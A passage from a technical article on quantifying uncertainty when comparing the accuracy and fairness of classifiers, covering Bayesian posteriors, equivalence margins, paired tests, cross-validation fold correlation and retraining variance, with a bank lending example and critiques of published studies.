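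The 2023 version also gives a probability of 0.69 that the rival is more accurate but less fair. If the two accuracies were equal, each classifier would have about a 0.5 probability of being more accurate, so the posterior and the printed scores were probably not computed from exactly the same counts. Barrainkua and colleagues note that their replications of earlier results were very close but not identical.

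Both versions redraw the confusion matrices, so their probabilities apply to another test of the same size. In the bank example, redrawing them would lower the probability that B has the smaller gap from 0.81 to about 0.73.

### Who sets the margin

The margin can decide the outcome, so it matters who chooses it and when. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) leaves the choice to the analyst's experience and says there is no uniquely correct choice of limits. Benavoli and colleagues call 0.01 reasonable for accuracy but say other fields may need a different value. Barrainkua and colleagues also say the margins depend on the application, though their main experiments use 0.01 for both metrics.

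With a margin of 0.01 for both metrics, the bank would ignore an accuracy difference of up to three decisions out of the 300 in its test set. But it would count a single decision about a younger good risk as important, because that decision changes the equal-opportunity gap by nearly three times the margin.

People affected by the classifier may also disagree about how large a difference is negligible. A lender might not care about a gap of two percentage points, but it would mean 200 more rejections among 10,000 creditworthy younger applicants than if they were rejected at the older group's rate. The posterior gives the probability of each outcome only after someone has chosen the margins, so it can't settle this disagreement.

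Barrainkua and colleagues argue that the margin has only a minor influence on the probabilities and doesn't change the main finding. Their results on German Credit support the claim about the main finding better than the claim about the probabilities. In one comparison, a trade-off was the most common outcome at every margin they tried. But the method of Donini and colleagues was practically better in 1% of 10,000 cross-validations with no margin, 15% with a margin of 0.01, and 37% with a margin of 0.02.

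One remedy is to report results for several margins, as in the table for A and B. *Bayesian Approaches to Testing a Point ("Null") Hypothesis* quotes similar advice for cases in which the posterior is only moderately narrow and lies near the value being tested. Publishing the draws would let readers apply their own margins. A researcher who wants to declare a winner still needs to choose a margin before seeing the results, because otherwise they could pick whichever margin favours their preferred method.

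### Three or more metrics

A classifier is less likely to beat another on every metric as more metrics are added. If two classifiers were equally good and their differences on each metric were independent, the chance that one of them would lead on every metric would be 50% with two metrics, 25% with three, and about 6% with five.

Each added metric lowers the probability that one method is better on all of them, but fairness metrics are usually related, so the probability falls more slowly than it would if they were independent. In the bank example, without a margin, B has a 44% probability of being better than A on both accuracy and the equal-opportunity gap. Adding the demographic-parity gap lowers this to about 36%. It would be about 32% if the difference between A and B on the demographic-parity gap were independent of the other two differences.

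Barrainkua and colleagues added a third metric, the demographic-parity gap, to two comparisons on German Credit. In one, the leading method then won 78% of cross-validations, down from 83%. In the other, the method of Donini and colleagues won 8%, down from 15%. The chance of a tie also fell, because a tie requires small differences on every metric.

They count nine possible outcomes for three metrics: a win for A, a win for B, equivalence and six trade-offs. This leaves out trade-offs in which the methods tie on one metric. If each metric can favour A, favour B or be a tie, there are 27 combinations: one equivalence, seven wins for A, seven wins for B and twelve trade-offs.

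With enough metrics, every method may be Pareto-optimal. Barrainkua and colleagues therefore consider more than three metrics impractical, although the calculation works with any number. A bank that cares about more than three would have to decide which ones matter most, or how much accuracy it would give up for a smaller gap.

### Both classifiers face the same people

The bank tested A and B on the same 300 applicants, but the probabilities so far come from independent draws, as if it had tested each classifier on a different set. Both classifiers may misclassify an applicant whose record is misleading, and such shared errors cancel when the bank subtracts one score from the other.

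*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to evaluating language models, gives the standard error of a difference between two systems tested on the same questions:

Standard error of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two scores, and r is the correlation between the systems' results on individual questions. Using independent draws means treating r as zero. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains that this counts the variation between easy and hard tasks twice. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes software that can do both the paired and unpaired calculations.

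In their published procedure, Barrainkua and colleagues draw each classifier's confusion matrices from that classifier's own counts. No step links the two classifiers' draws, so the procedure treats them as independent. Benavoli and colleagues, from whom Barrainkua's group takes the region of practical equivalence, pair the results by using the same training and test sets for both classifiers and analysing the difference in accuracy on each test set.

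Pairing can make the bank's comparison of A and B much more precise. The confusion matrices show that A approved 27 of the 35 younger good risks and B approved 29, but not whether B approved the same 27 people plus two more. If it did, and if A and B disagree about as few people as the counts allow, they make different decisions about 13 of the 300 applicants, with B right about seven and A right about six. Pairing then reduces the standard error of the difference between their equal-opportunity gaps from 0.102 to 0.042.

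The bank can build this into the posterior by replacing each group's two four-cell matrices with one eight-cell table. Each cell is one combination of the actual outcome, A's decision and B's decision. For example, one cell contains the good risks whom B approved and A rejected. The bank starts with half an imaginary person in each cell, which gives each classifier on its own the same prior as before. It then adds the test counts, draws probabilities for all eight cells together and calculates both classifiers' metrics from the same draw.

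The results depend on how far the two classifiers' decisions overlap:

| Decisions about the good risks | Probability that B has the smaller gap |
|---|---|
| A and B disagree about 8 people, the fewest possible | 0.98 |
| Independent draws, overlap ignored | 0.81 |
| A and B disagree about 56 people, the most possible | 0.79 |

Each classifier has the same confusion matrix in all three rows. Independent draws give nearly the same answer as the most extreme disagreement, but such disagreement is unlikely between two classifiers trained on similar data. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* predicts positive correlations even between unrelated language models. If that also holds for fairness-aware classifiers, independent draws usually overstate the uncertainty of a comparison.

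With the fewest possible disagreements and a margin of 0.01, the probability that B is practically better rises from 53% to about 82%, which is still below the 95% threshold. Part of the increase comes from the accuracy comparison, where the probability that the two accuracies differ by no more than 0.01 rises from 22% to about 54%. This makes B less likely to fall short of being practically better because its accuracy is too low.

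Independent draws are appropriate when researchers test two systems on separate samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) models this case by giving each language model its own uniform prior. Independent draws are also the only simple option for a reader who has just the two published confusion matrices. *prob_conf_mat*, a Python package that compares experiments using their confusion matrices, can't recover the overlap from them. For a paired comparison, researchers would have to publish both classifiers' predictions for each test case, or at least the eight counts for each group.

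## Whether cross-validation folds count as separate evidence

The procedure for a single test uses one confusion matrix per group. Ten-fold cross-validation of German Credit produces ten per group, with 100 people in each fold. Adding up each group's ten matrices and calculating the posterior as if one classifier had been tested on all 1,000 people would usually make the posterior too narrow, because the ten results are correlated.

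### Why the results move together

Any two of the ten classifiers share 800 of their 900 training cases. Suppose the dataset contains unusually many younger people who defaulted. Each training set will contain most of them, so all ten classifiers will tend to reject younger applicants, and the younger group's TPR will be low in every fold. With another sample of 1,000 people, it might be high in every fold. Averaging the ten scores reduces the chance variation from who is in each test fold, but leaves most of the chance variation from who is in the training data.

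To calculate the effect, let V be the variance of one fold's result over repeated samples of people, and let ρ be the correlation between any two folds. The sum of K results then contains K variances and K(K − 1) covariances, each equal to ρV. Dividing by K² gives the variance of the average:

Variance of the average = [KV + K(K − 1)ρV]/K² = V × [1 + (K − 1)ρ]/K

The variance of the mean over K folds is V/K if the folds are independent (ρ = 0) and V if they are perfectly correlated, in which case averaging ten folds is no more precise than using one. With K = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the variance is 0.19V, nearly twice the 0.1V for independent folds. In the earlier German Credit example, a correlation of 0.1 raises the standard error of the equal-opportunity gap over the whole dataset from 4.0 to 5.5 points.

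### Why one cross-validation does not reveal ρ

The spread of the ten results shows how much the folds differ from each other, but a shared error moves them all in the same direction and leaves the spread unchanged. Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, showed that the expected sample variance of the fold results is V(1 − ρ). A researcher therefore has one measured quantity and two unknowns. If the accuracies of ten folds have a standard deviation of 4 points, all of the following are possible:

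| Fold correlation ρ | Standard deviation of one fold's result | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 points | 1.3 points |
| 0.1 | 4.2 points | 1.8 points |
| 0.5 | 5.7 points | 4.2 points |

Bengio and Grandvalet (2004) proved in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* that no formula can estimate this variance without bias for every distribution of the data. Every method in use is therefore either biased or correct only under extra assumptions.

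The simplest assumption is ρ = 1/K, an approximation that goes back to Nadeau and Bengio. According to Barrainkua and colleagues, it is accurate for algorithms that cannot fit very complex patterns relative to the size of the training set, and for algorithms that are hardly affected by small changes in the training data. This assumption makes the variance 2 − 1/K times the value for independent folds, which is 1.8 times with five folds and 1.9 times with ten. Benavoli and colleagues also use this assumption in their Bayesian comparisons. In their 2019 work on two-fold cross-validation, Ruibo Wang and Jihong Li allowed any value of ρ from zero to 1/K.

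### The effective confusion matrix

Barrainkua and colleagues adapt an idea from Wang and Li to bring the correlation into the posterior. They sum a group's confusion matrices over all folds and scale the counts down until the matrix carries the right amount of uncertainty:

Effective confusion matrix = sum of the folds' matrices/[1 + (K − 1)ρ]

The divisor follows from the variance formula. Suppose a group has n actual positives, split evenly over the K folds, and the classifiers label a share p of them positive. Each fold contains n/K positives, so its TPR has a variance of Kp(1 − p)/n, and the average TPR over the folds has a variance of p(1 − p)[1 + (K − 1)ρ]/n. The TPR from a single test with m independent positives would have a variance of p(1 − p)/m, which equals the variance of the average when m = n/[1 + (K − 1)ρ].

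With K = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so the 1,000 people in German Credit count as about 526, still more than the 300 in the test set of a single 70/30 split. With ρ = 1, they would count as 100, the size of one fold.

All four counts shrink by the same factor, so the group's rates stay the same and only the uncertainty grows. Suppose the ten classifiers together approve 88 of the 110 younger good risks. The effective counts are then 46.3 approvals and 11.6 rejections, and the Dirichlet distribution accepts such fractions. With the flat prior, the posterior for the TPR has a mean of 0.790 and a standard deviation of 0.052. The unscaled counts would give almost the same mean, 0.795, but a standard deviation of 0.038.

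If the researcher knows only that ρ lies in some range, Barrainkua and colleagues average the scaling factor over that range. If the range is 0 to 0.1, the 1,000 people count as about 713.

### Estimating ρ for each method and group

Setting ρ to 1/K assumes the same correlation for every method and group, although some methods give much less stable results than others when the folds change. Barrainkua and colleagues therefore estimate ρ separately for each method and group, relative to a non-linear SVM whose correlation they assume to be ρ₀ = 1/K.

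Let r be the variance of the target method's cross-validation average divided by the variance of the reference method's average. If a single fold has the same variance V for both methods, V and K cancel:

r = [1 + (K − 1)ρ₁]/[1 + (K − 1)ρ₀]

Solving for the target method's correlation gives:

ρ₁ = [(r − 1) + r(K − 1)ρ₀]/(K − 1)

The method effectively multiplies the reference divisor by r. A target method with the same variance as the SVM keeps ρ = 0.1 and a divisor of 1.9. If it has twice the SVM's variance, the divisor is 3.8 and ρ is 0.31, so 1,000 people count as 263.

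Both published versions of the paper print r in the main text as reference over target, but the derivation in the appendix requires target over reference. With the printed ratio, a method with twice the SVM's variance would have r = 0.5 and a divisor of 0.95. Its 1,000 people would count as 1,053, more than the dataset contains, even though the method is unstable. The published results show wider posteriors for unstable methods, which fits the appendix version.

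The researcher still has to estimate r without knowing either variance. Barrainkua and colleagues use a procedure by Nadeau and Bengio that deliberately overestimates each variance:

1. Split the dataset at random into two halves with no people in common.
2. Run a full cross-validation on each half and record the two results.
3. Square the difference between them and divide by two.
4. Repeat this with J random splits and average.

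The halves share no people, so their results are independent, and step 3 gives an unbiased estimate of the variance of cross-validation on half the data. As an estimate of the variance for the full dataset, it is normally too high. Because the procedure accepts this bias, Bengio and Grandvalet's theorem does not rule it out. Barrainkua and colleagues rely on the bias cancelling when they divide one method's estimate by the other's.

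This requires 2J additional cross-validations per method, each on half of the data. With ten folds and J = 5, that is 100 extra training runs, compared with ten for the original cross-validation. The reference method also requires 100 extra runs, so comparing two other methods with it takes 300.

Barrainkua and colleagues consider J = 5 enough for German Credit. They support this with a plot in which the ratio r settles quickly for one pair of methods, fair empirical risk minimisation and the SVM. But five squared differences are little data for estimating a variance. If the differences were independent and normally distributed, and the two methods' results were unrelated, the estimated ratio for two equally stable methods would fall between 0.14 and 7.1 in 95% of cases. Running both methods on the same halves should make the ratio steadier, because an unusual split affects both.

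They consider J = 1 sufficient for large datasets. Each variance then comes from a single squared difference, which is a very noisy estimate however many people each half contains. But they say that ρ = 1/K becomes accurate for large datasets, and Barrainkua and colleagues recommended it for them in 2023 as the alternative that needs less computation. The extra runs matter most for small datasets, where they also take the least computation.

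### How much the resulting regions cover

The earlier coverage figures from 10,000 cross-validations of German Credit are based on the assumption that ρ = 1/K. In 2024, Barrainkua and colleagues also calculated the 95% highest density regions with ρ set in three other ways.

The table shows the average share of results inside the region, with the region's average area in brackets, for seven of the 13 methods. The last column uses the relative estimate as an upper limit and also averages over lower values. "Post-processing" is Hardt and colleagues' method.

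| Method | ρ = 1/K | ρ from 0 to 1/K | Relative estimate | Relative estimate as upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 100.0% (0.0201) | 100.0% (0.0148) | 100.0% (0.0201) | 100.0% (0.0148) |
| Linear SVM | 100.0% (0.0205) | 99.9% (0.0154) | 100.0% (0.0243) | 99.9% (0.0168) |
| Feldman and colleagues' method with logistic regression | 100.0% (0.0208) | 100.0% (0.0154) | 100.0% (0.0182) | 99.9% (0.0143) |
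| Zafar and colleagues' method | 100.0% (0.0205) | 100.0% (0.0153) | 100.0% (0.0269) | 100.0% (0.0178) |
| Logistic regression with post-processing | 90.3% (0.0210) | 82.1% (0.0156) | 99.0% (0.0414) | 92.8% (0.0232) |
| SVM with post-processing | 94.1% (0.0203) | 88.7% (0.0151) | 99.5% (0.0413) | 95.8% (0.0230) |
| Linear SVM with post-processing | 92.9% (0.0196) | 86.9% (0.0145) | 100.0% (0.0904) | 99.0% (0.0381) |

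For the ten methods without post-processing, the region holds more than 99.6% of the results under every choice of ρ, so the choice mainly affects the region's size. The choice of ρ matters much more for the three methods with post-processing. With logistic regression, for example, switching from ρ = 1/K to the relative estimate raised the share of results inside the region from 90.3% to 99.0% but nearly doubled the region's area.

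The areas for the linear version of fair empirical risk minimisation differ between the main table and the extended one, for example 0.0109 and 0.0093 under ρ = 1/K. Barrainkua and colleagues also published the extended table in 2023 with identical figures, but that caption listed sex as the sensitive attribute and the 2024 caption lists age, so one of them is presumably wrong. Neither discrepancy affects the contrast between methods with and without post-processing.

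Barrainkua and colleagues choose the approximation whose region holds the most results, and use the area only to break ties. This rule favours wide regions, since a region covering every possible value would always hold 100%. If a 95% region should hold 95% of the results, 99.0% is almost as far off as 90.3%. By that standard, using the relative estimate as an upper limit works best for logistic regression and the non-linear SVM with post-processing. For the linear SVM with post-processing, ρ = 1/K comes closest to 95%, and its region is less than a quarter the size of the relative estimate's.

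But 95% may be too low a target. All the partitions reuse the same 1,000 people, so a region that also allows for the variation from sampling new people should contain more than 95% of such results. This experiment doesn't show how much more, so it cannot identify the correct value of ρ.

The rise from 90.3% to 99.0% is also about what any doubling of the area would produce. If the results are roughly normally distributed, doubling a region's area squares the share of results that fall outside it. For logistic regression with post-processing, 9.7% of results fall outside the region under ρ = 1/K. Squaring 0.097 gives 0.009, which would leave 99.1% inside.

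The better evidence for the relative estimate is which regions it enlarges. Its regions for the three post-processing methods are 2.0 to 4.6 times as large as under ρ = 1/K, while those for the other ten methods range from an eighth smaller to nearly a third larger. The half-sized cross-validations therefore correctly identify the methods whose scores depend most on the partition, even if they overestimate how much wider the posterior should be.

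### What the relative estimate assumes

The formula for r assumes that a single fold has the same variance for both methods, so it attributes any difference in variance between them to their fold correlations. Barrainkua and colleagues write that various experiments support this assumption. However, in their own model, the variance of a fold's TPR depends on the rate p through the factor p(1 − p). If the SVM approved 90% of younger good risks and another method approved 80%, the second method's variance would be 0.16/0.09 = 1.78 times as large, even with the same fold correlation.

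Because of this difference, the relative estimate would give a correlation of 0.26 instead of 0.1, and the 190 younger people would count as 56 instead of 100. The posterior already accounts for the lower approval rate, because it uses the second method's own counts. The relative estimate would therefore count the same difference twice and make the standard deviation of the TPR about a third too large.

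An unstable method may also have more variable results in each fold, rather than more strongly correlated ones, and the relative estimate would again give a higher ρ. It is safer to treat the divisor as a general allowance for instability than to interpret ρ as a correlation. With ten folds and the SVM as the reference, the formula gives an impossible correlation, greater than 1, for any r above 5.3. The areas for the linear SVM with post-processing suggest a ratio of about 4.6, not far below that limit.

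The effective matrix also uses the same ρ for every metric. Barrainkua and colleagues derive the divisor for the TPR and extend it to the false positive rate by assuming the same correlation. Suppose the correlation in the younger group were 0.3 for the TPR and 0.1 for the false positive rate. The 110 good risks would need a divisor of 3.7 and the 80 bad risks a divisor of 1.9. Using both divisors would reduce the share of good risks in the matrix from 58% to 41%, which would distort the group's accuracy. Using one divisor for both good and bad risks would give the wrong uncertainty for at least one rate.

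A similar problem arises if a researcher uses a different ρ for each group and then adds the groups' effective matrices to calculate overall accuracy. With ρ = 0.3 for younger people and 0.1 for older people, the younger group would shrink from 19% of the total to 11%. If a method labelled 75% of older and 63% of younger people correctly, its overall accuracy would appear to rise by about one percentage point, the same as the margin Barrainkua and colleagues use to decide whether a difference matters. The researcher can avoid this by calculating each group's accuracy and weighting it by the group's original size.

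Finally, the half-sized cross-validations must overestimate the variance by the same factor for every method. This is doubtful for post-processing, which relies on rates estimated from the smaller group. Half of German Credit contains only about 55 younger good risks, and a method that depends on them directly may lose more stability than one that learns mainly from the whole dataset. If so, r would be too large for the post-processing methods, which could help explain why their regions contain nearly all the results.

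## Whether the uncertainty concerns one classifier or the method that trains it

Ten-fold cross-validation averages the results of ten classifiers, but a bank uses only one, usually trained afterwards on all the data. Even if the researcher gets the fold correlation exactly right, the resulting interval may describe something other than what the bank needs to know. There are three things it could be asking:

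- How would the classifier it already has score among all the people who might apply?
- How would the score change if the bank trained the classifier again on the same data?
- How would the method score if someone trained it on data about other people?

The first question matters to a bank that has bought classifier A from a vendor. The second matters to a team that must rerun its training after a software update. The third matters to a bank that retrains every year on new borrowers, and to researchers who recommend a method to others.

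### Which evaluation answers which question

| Question | What varies | Suitable evaluation | What the evaluation leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| This classifier, whole population | People in the test set | Hold-out test with a posterior or confidence interval | All effects of retraining |
| Same method, same data | Chance events during training | Repeated runs on one fixed split | Sampling error in the training and test data |
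| Same method, new data | People in the training set, as well as chance events during training | New samples, or resampling as a substitute | Differences between this population and others |

A hold-out posterior treats the classifier as fixed, so testing A on a million applicants would shrink the standard deviation of its equal-opportunity gap from 0.074 almost to zero without showing what gap a retrained classifier would have. Retraining A a thousand times and testing every version on the same 300 applicants would show how the gap varies across retrained classifiers, but every estimate of the younger group's TPR would still depend on the same 35 good risks.

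Barrainkua and colleagues ran 10,000 cross-validations on German Credit. These fall between the second question and the third, because the training sets vary but are all drawn from the same 1,000 people.

In 2021, Stephen Bates, Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani proved that, for linear regression fitted by least squares, cross-validation estimates the average error of models trained on other samples from the same population, rather than the error of the model trained on the data at hand. In the standard linear regression model, cross-validation uses only the distances between the data points and the fitted line. Those distances carry no information about how far the fitted line is from the true one, so an unlucky sample that produces a poor model does not produce a noticeably worse score. Bates and his colleagues also found that the usual intervals are often too narrow because the folds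 are correlated, and proposed a nested form of cross-validation to correct this.

The proof suggests that a cross-validated gap is better evidence about the method than about the bank's final classifier, although it doesn't cover classifiers or fairness gaps. If the bank trains that classifier on all 1,000 people, it has nobody left to test it on. To test it, the bank would have to keep some people out of the training data or wait until new borrowers have repaid or defaulted.

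### Data order in neural networks

Training a neural network involves chance even when the data stay the same. The network starts with random weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It then makes many passes, called epochs, through the training cases, usually in a new random order each time. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) tested whether the starting weights or the data order affects fairness scores more.

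Their main experiment used a small network that predicts income from US census data, with gender as the sensitive attribute and about 137,000 training cases. They kept the data split fixed and trained the network for 300 epochs per run, with 50 runs varying both the random weights and the random order, 50 varying only the weights, and 50 varying only the order. They measured unfairness as the average of the absolute gaps in TPR and false positive rate (FPR).

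The final scores were spread about as widely when only the data order varied as when both varied, and much less widely when only the starting weights varied. Ganesh and colleagues also compared the runs epoch by epoch. The fairness scores of runs with the same data order had an average correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.04 for runs with the same starting weights. The pattern was the same when the network predicted employment (0.89 and 0.01) or whether a person in a photograph was smiling (0.92 and 0.01).

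The researchers trace the effect to under-represented groups. In the income data, high-earning women are the smallest group. After epoch 100, when overall performance had settled, the share of these women whose prediction changed at least once was almost twice as high as in any other group. The most recent training cases have the most influence on such predictions. When the researchers took 1,000 saved networks with different histories and trained them all on the same sequence of cases, the networks' fairness scores moved closer together as the sequence grew longer.

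A developer could exploit this. One extra epoch whose final examples included equal numbers of high-earning and low-earning women made the network about as fair as common debiasing methods did. When the final examples included three low-earning women for every high-earning one, the network became less fair than before. A good score from one selected run may therefore be accurate for that classifier but unrepresentative of the method.

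Fixing the order can make the score repeatable, but the score may still be atypical. Some noise can also remain, since Qian and colleagues' 16 runs with identical seeds still differed.

Because recent cases matter so much, Ganesh and colleagues propose measuring fairness after many epochs of a single run instead of training the network many times. This could take one fiftieth of the computing time. They compared the scores from 200 epochs of one run with the final scores of 200 runs. The largest difference between the two cumulative distributions was 0.07, with a p-value of 0.712. They interpret the p-value as the probability that the two sets of scores have the same distribution, which is a common misreading. With about 200 scores in each set, the test could detect only differences of roughly 0.14 or more. The shortcut looks promising for networks like these, but it can measure only how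 much scores vary when the network is retrained on the same data.

### Twenty seeds with identical results

A seed check can also show no variation for reasons unrelated to retraining. *Fairness Theatre* reports a seed check on a correction to a college's early-warning system, which predicts whether students will complete their programmes. The researchers ran the correction with 20 random seeds, and every gender group's rates were the same in all 20 runs, even for the 42 students of unknown gender.

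However, the seeds affected only an auxiliary logistic regression that the correction uses. The researchers did not retrain the classifier, and the correction changed none of its predictions when applied to gender, so these rates could not have varied. For age, the correction changed 86 of the 42,138 test predictions in each of 19 runs and 87 in the other run.

The rates for the 42 students are still very uncertain because the group is small. The 95% bootstrap interval for their FPR, for example, goes from 0.12 to 0.48, and running more seeds would not narrow it.

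### Many models from resampled training data

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, approximated the effect of new training data by resampling the people a classifier learns from. They split a dataset into training and test parts, drew 101 bootstrap samples from the training part, and trained one model on each. They tested all 101 models on the same people and repeated the procedure for ten splits.

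They measured how far the models agree about each person. If B models classify someone, with B₁ positive and B₀ negative predictions, the chance that two randomly chosen models agree is:

Self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁/[B(B − 1)]

If 80 of 101 models approve an applicant and 21 reject them, the self-consistency is 0.67. An even split gives about 0.5, and full agreement gives 1.

For random forests on COMPAS, about half of the people in the test set had a self-consistency below 0.7, meaning that at least 19 of the 101 models disagreed with the majority. For nearly a quarter of the test set, the models were almost evenly divided. The pattern was nearly the same for white and non-white defendants, so comparing the groups would not reveal it. A posterior for group rates also wouldn't show whether another training sample would have reversed a given defendant's prediction. Bootstrapping may exaggerate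 the disagreement somewhat, because each sample contains on average only 63% of the people in the training data, some of them repeated.

Although individual predictions varied so much, the average group error rates were close. For logistic regression on COMPAS, the published false positive rates averaged 14.7% for non-white and 12.6% for white defendants, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. Cooper and colleagues also let the 101 models vote and made a prediction only for people with a self-consistency of at least 0.75, which requires at least 87 models to agree. The gap was 3.0 points with this method and 1.8 points with a second version that averaged models before the vote, so voting did not reliably reduce the gap.

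They conclude that most fairness benchmarks are close to fair before anyone applies a fairness method, and that researchers who found large gaps had often looked at too few models. They also report that individual models had "radically different" error rates for the groups. Both can be true because the published gap is the difference between the groups' average error rates across models, so gaps in opposite directions cancel. A bank that uses one of these models still has to test that model, because its own gap may be large.

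The published rates also understate some gaps. The paper defines the false positive rate in the usual way, as a share of actual negatives. In its tables, however, each group's false positive and false negative rates add up to the group's total error rate. For women in German Credit, logistic regression has rates of 16.2% and 7.1% and a total error of 23.3%. With the usual definition, the total error would have to lie between the two rates. The tables must therefore give both kinds of error as shares of everyone in the group. The published shares of positive predictions make it possible to work out approximate rates under the usual definition:

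| Average over single models, German Credit | Published false positive rate, women and men | Usual FPR, women and men | TPR, women and men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 16.2% and 15.5% | 80% and 58% | 91% and 88% |
| Decision trees | 15.6% and 14.9% | 58% and 55% | 76% and 77% |
| Random forests | 13.8% and 16.3% | 68% and 61% | 85% and 84% |

The equal-opportunity gaps are still no larger than about 3 points, which supports the claim of near-equality for that metric. But the FPR gap for logistic regression is about 22 points instead of 0.7. This doesn't establish a disparity, since the women's total error rate has a standard deviation of 6.9 points over the ten splits. The converted rates are also rough, because the figures imply that 80% of the women were good risks in two of the experiments but 73% in the third. The COMPAS gap would grow too, from 2.1 points to about 8 if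 half of the non-white defendants and two fifths of the white ones had been rearrested.

Another limitation of the voting results is that they leave out everyone on whom the models disagreed too much. On German Credit, the vote of 101 decision trees made no prediction for 65.2% of women and 65.2% of men. It labelled almost all of the others good risks (99.6% of the women and 97.7% of the men), so the true positive rates for women and men were bound to be nearly equal. The bank would need another way to decide about the two thirds of applicants who received no prediction.

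### Splitting the uncertainty into four parts

Panero, Wit and Scutari (2026), in *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models*, divide the uncertainty about a prediction into four terms:

Total uncertainty = aleatoric + estimation + selection + data

- The aleatoric term is the chance that remains in individual outcomes even when the model and its parameters are known. Two applicants with the same record may differ in whether they repay.
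- The estimation term comes from not knowing the best parameters for a given type of model.
- The selection term comes from not knowing which type of model and settings to use.
- The data term comes from having one sample of people rather than another.

If uncertainty means variance, the terms follow from the law of total variance, which the researchers apply once at each level. The law states that total variance is the average variance within cases plus the variance of the cases' averages. The same split applies to a measure of unfairness. The split has no separate term for randomness in training, such as data order.

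Panero and colleagues estimate the effects of parameters and data in two ways, but they do not estimate the selection term. Their frequentist method is a nested bootstrap:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample from the whole dataset.
2. Split it into a training part and a validation part.
3. Draw many bootstrap samples from the training part, and train a model with the required level of fairness on each.
4. Measure each model's unfairness and accuracy on the validation part.
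5. Repeat all of this many times, and examine unfairness and accuracy together.

The outer samples show how results depend on the data, and the inner samples show how they depend on the estimated parameters. As printed, however, the procedure can put copies of the same person in both the training and validation sets. With 70% of the sample used for training, about half of the validation cases would also appear in the training set. This matters little for a regression with a dozen predictors and thousands of people, but it would make flexible classifiers look too accurate. Setting aside the people used for validation before resampling avoids this.

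The second method computes a posterior over the model's parameters. Barrainkua and colleagues calculate their posterior from test counts, so it works for any classifier. Panero and colleagues instead use a regression model with separate coefficients for the sensitive attributes and for what the other predictors add. They calculate their posterior from the data used to fit the model. Each draw is a full set of coefficients, from which they calculate unfairness.

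Their measure of unfairness is not a gap between error rates. For a numerical outcome, it is the share of the variance in the model's predictions that comes from the sensitive attributes:

Unfairness = sensitive part/(sensitive part + remaining part)

For yes-or-no outcomes, the method uses a similar ratio based on how well the model fits the data. The user sets a target, such as 0.1, and the method shrinks the coefficients of the sensitive attributes until the fitted model meets it.

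They applied both methods to two real datasets, with race, sex and age as sensitive attributes and unfairness targets from 0.01 to 0.5. One dataset covers 20,800 US law students, whose undergraduate grades the models predict. The other is a version of COMPAS with 5,855 defendants. In the bootstrap, the models' unfairness was centred near the target, but some models exceeded it. The posterior was centred slightly above the target. The spread was wider for COMPAS than for the law students. The intervals for the coefficients were narrow enough to distinguish models with neighbouring targets for the law students, but for COMPAS even the intervals for targets of 0.2 and 0.5 overlapped.

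A developer who must stay below a limit with high probability therefore has to set the target below that limit, by an amount that depends on the data. Suppose the limit is 0.10 and the models' unfairness is normally distributed around the target with a standard deviation of 0.02. With a target of 0.10, half of the models would exceed the limit. To reduce this to 5%, the developer would need a target of about 0.067.

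Panero and colleagues recommend the bootstrap to a regulator who asks whether a procedure usually produces compliant models, and the posterior to an analyst who asks "whether this model complies". The bootstrap fits the regulator's question, which is about new training data. The recommendation of the posterior is less convincing, because a classifier in use has one fixed set of coefficients. The posterior describes other coefficients that the data also support, not how this classifier's decisions would turn out among new people. A hold-out test answers the analyst's question more directly.

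They also argue that quantifying the uncertainty accurately is impossible for post-processing methods, because these treat the model as a black box. This is true for a college that cannot retrain its vendor's model, but researchers who have the training code can rerun both the training and the post-processing, as Barrainkua and colleagues did in their cross-validations.

### Design decisions as a source of variation

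The selection term is hard to estimate because there is no natural list of the models a researcher might have chosen. Broden, Simson and Kern (2026), in *Conformal Prediction and the Many-Worlds of Fairness*, drew up such a list for predicting long-term unemployment in Germany. They combined five types of model with different training periods, sample sizes, features and other options to produce 900 versions of the classifier, and tested them all on the same 89,710 spells of unemployment.

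Each version returned a set of possible outcomes for each person, adjusted so that the set should contain the true outcome for 90% of people. Across all 900 versions, the median share of people whose set contained the true outcome was 91.2%, close to the target. The median was 88.6% for non-German women and 92.7% for non-German men, and both figures varied far more between versions than the overall figure did.

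This is evidence that design choices can affect minorities more than the average, although this kind of coverage is not an error-rate gap. The spread is also not a probability distribution. Broden and colleagues gave every version equal weight, and half of the versions deliberately left non-Germans out of the training data, which could itself widen the range for non-Germans.

### What a complete report would combine

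A complete report would need a posterior or confidence interval for the classifier in use, the spread over repeated training runs, the spread over new training samples, and results for other reasonable designs. It would also need to state which of these sources of variation each interval includes. To show how much this can matter, the example below uses invented figures. It assumes that retraining on the same data changes A's true equal-opportunity gap with a standard deviation of 0.03, and that training on a new sample of people adds an independent standard deviation of 0.05. The bank has tested only A.

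| What the bank wants to know | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| A's true gap | 0.074 |
| Average gap after retraining on the same data | 0.080 |
| Average gap over new training samples | 0.094 |
| Gap of the next classifier trained on new data | 0.111 |

Averaging over 25 training runs on the same data would lower the third figure only from 0.094 to 0.090, because averaging reduces only the variation caused by randomness in training.

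To estimate these parts of the uncertainty, a researcher could set aside a test set, draw 20 bootstrap samples from the remaining people, and train five classifiers on each sample with different seeds. Differences between classifiers trained on the same sample would show the effect of chance in training, and differences between the 20 sample averages would mainly show the effect of which people were in the training data. The posterior for each classifier would add the uncertainty from the test set. The researcher should also record accuracy and fairness together for every run.

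This takes 100 training runs. The researcher would then repeat the procedure for a few other designs and list the results separately, because nobody knows how probable each design is. A lender today would need to run the procedure on its own data, because German Credit describes borrowers from the 1970s.

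## What can be learned about small groups

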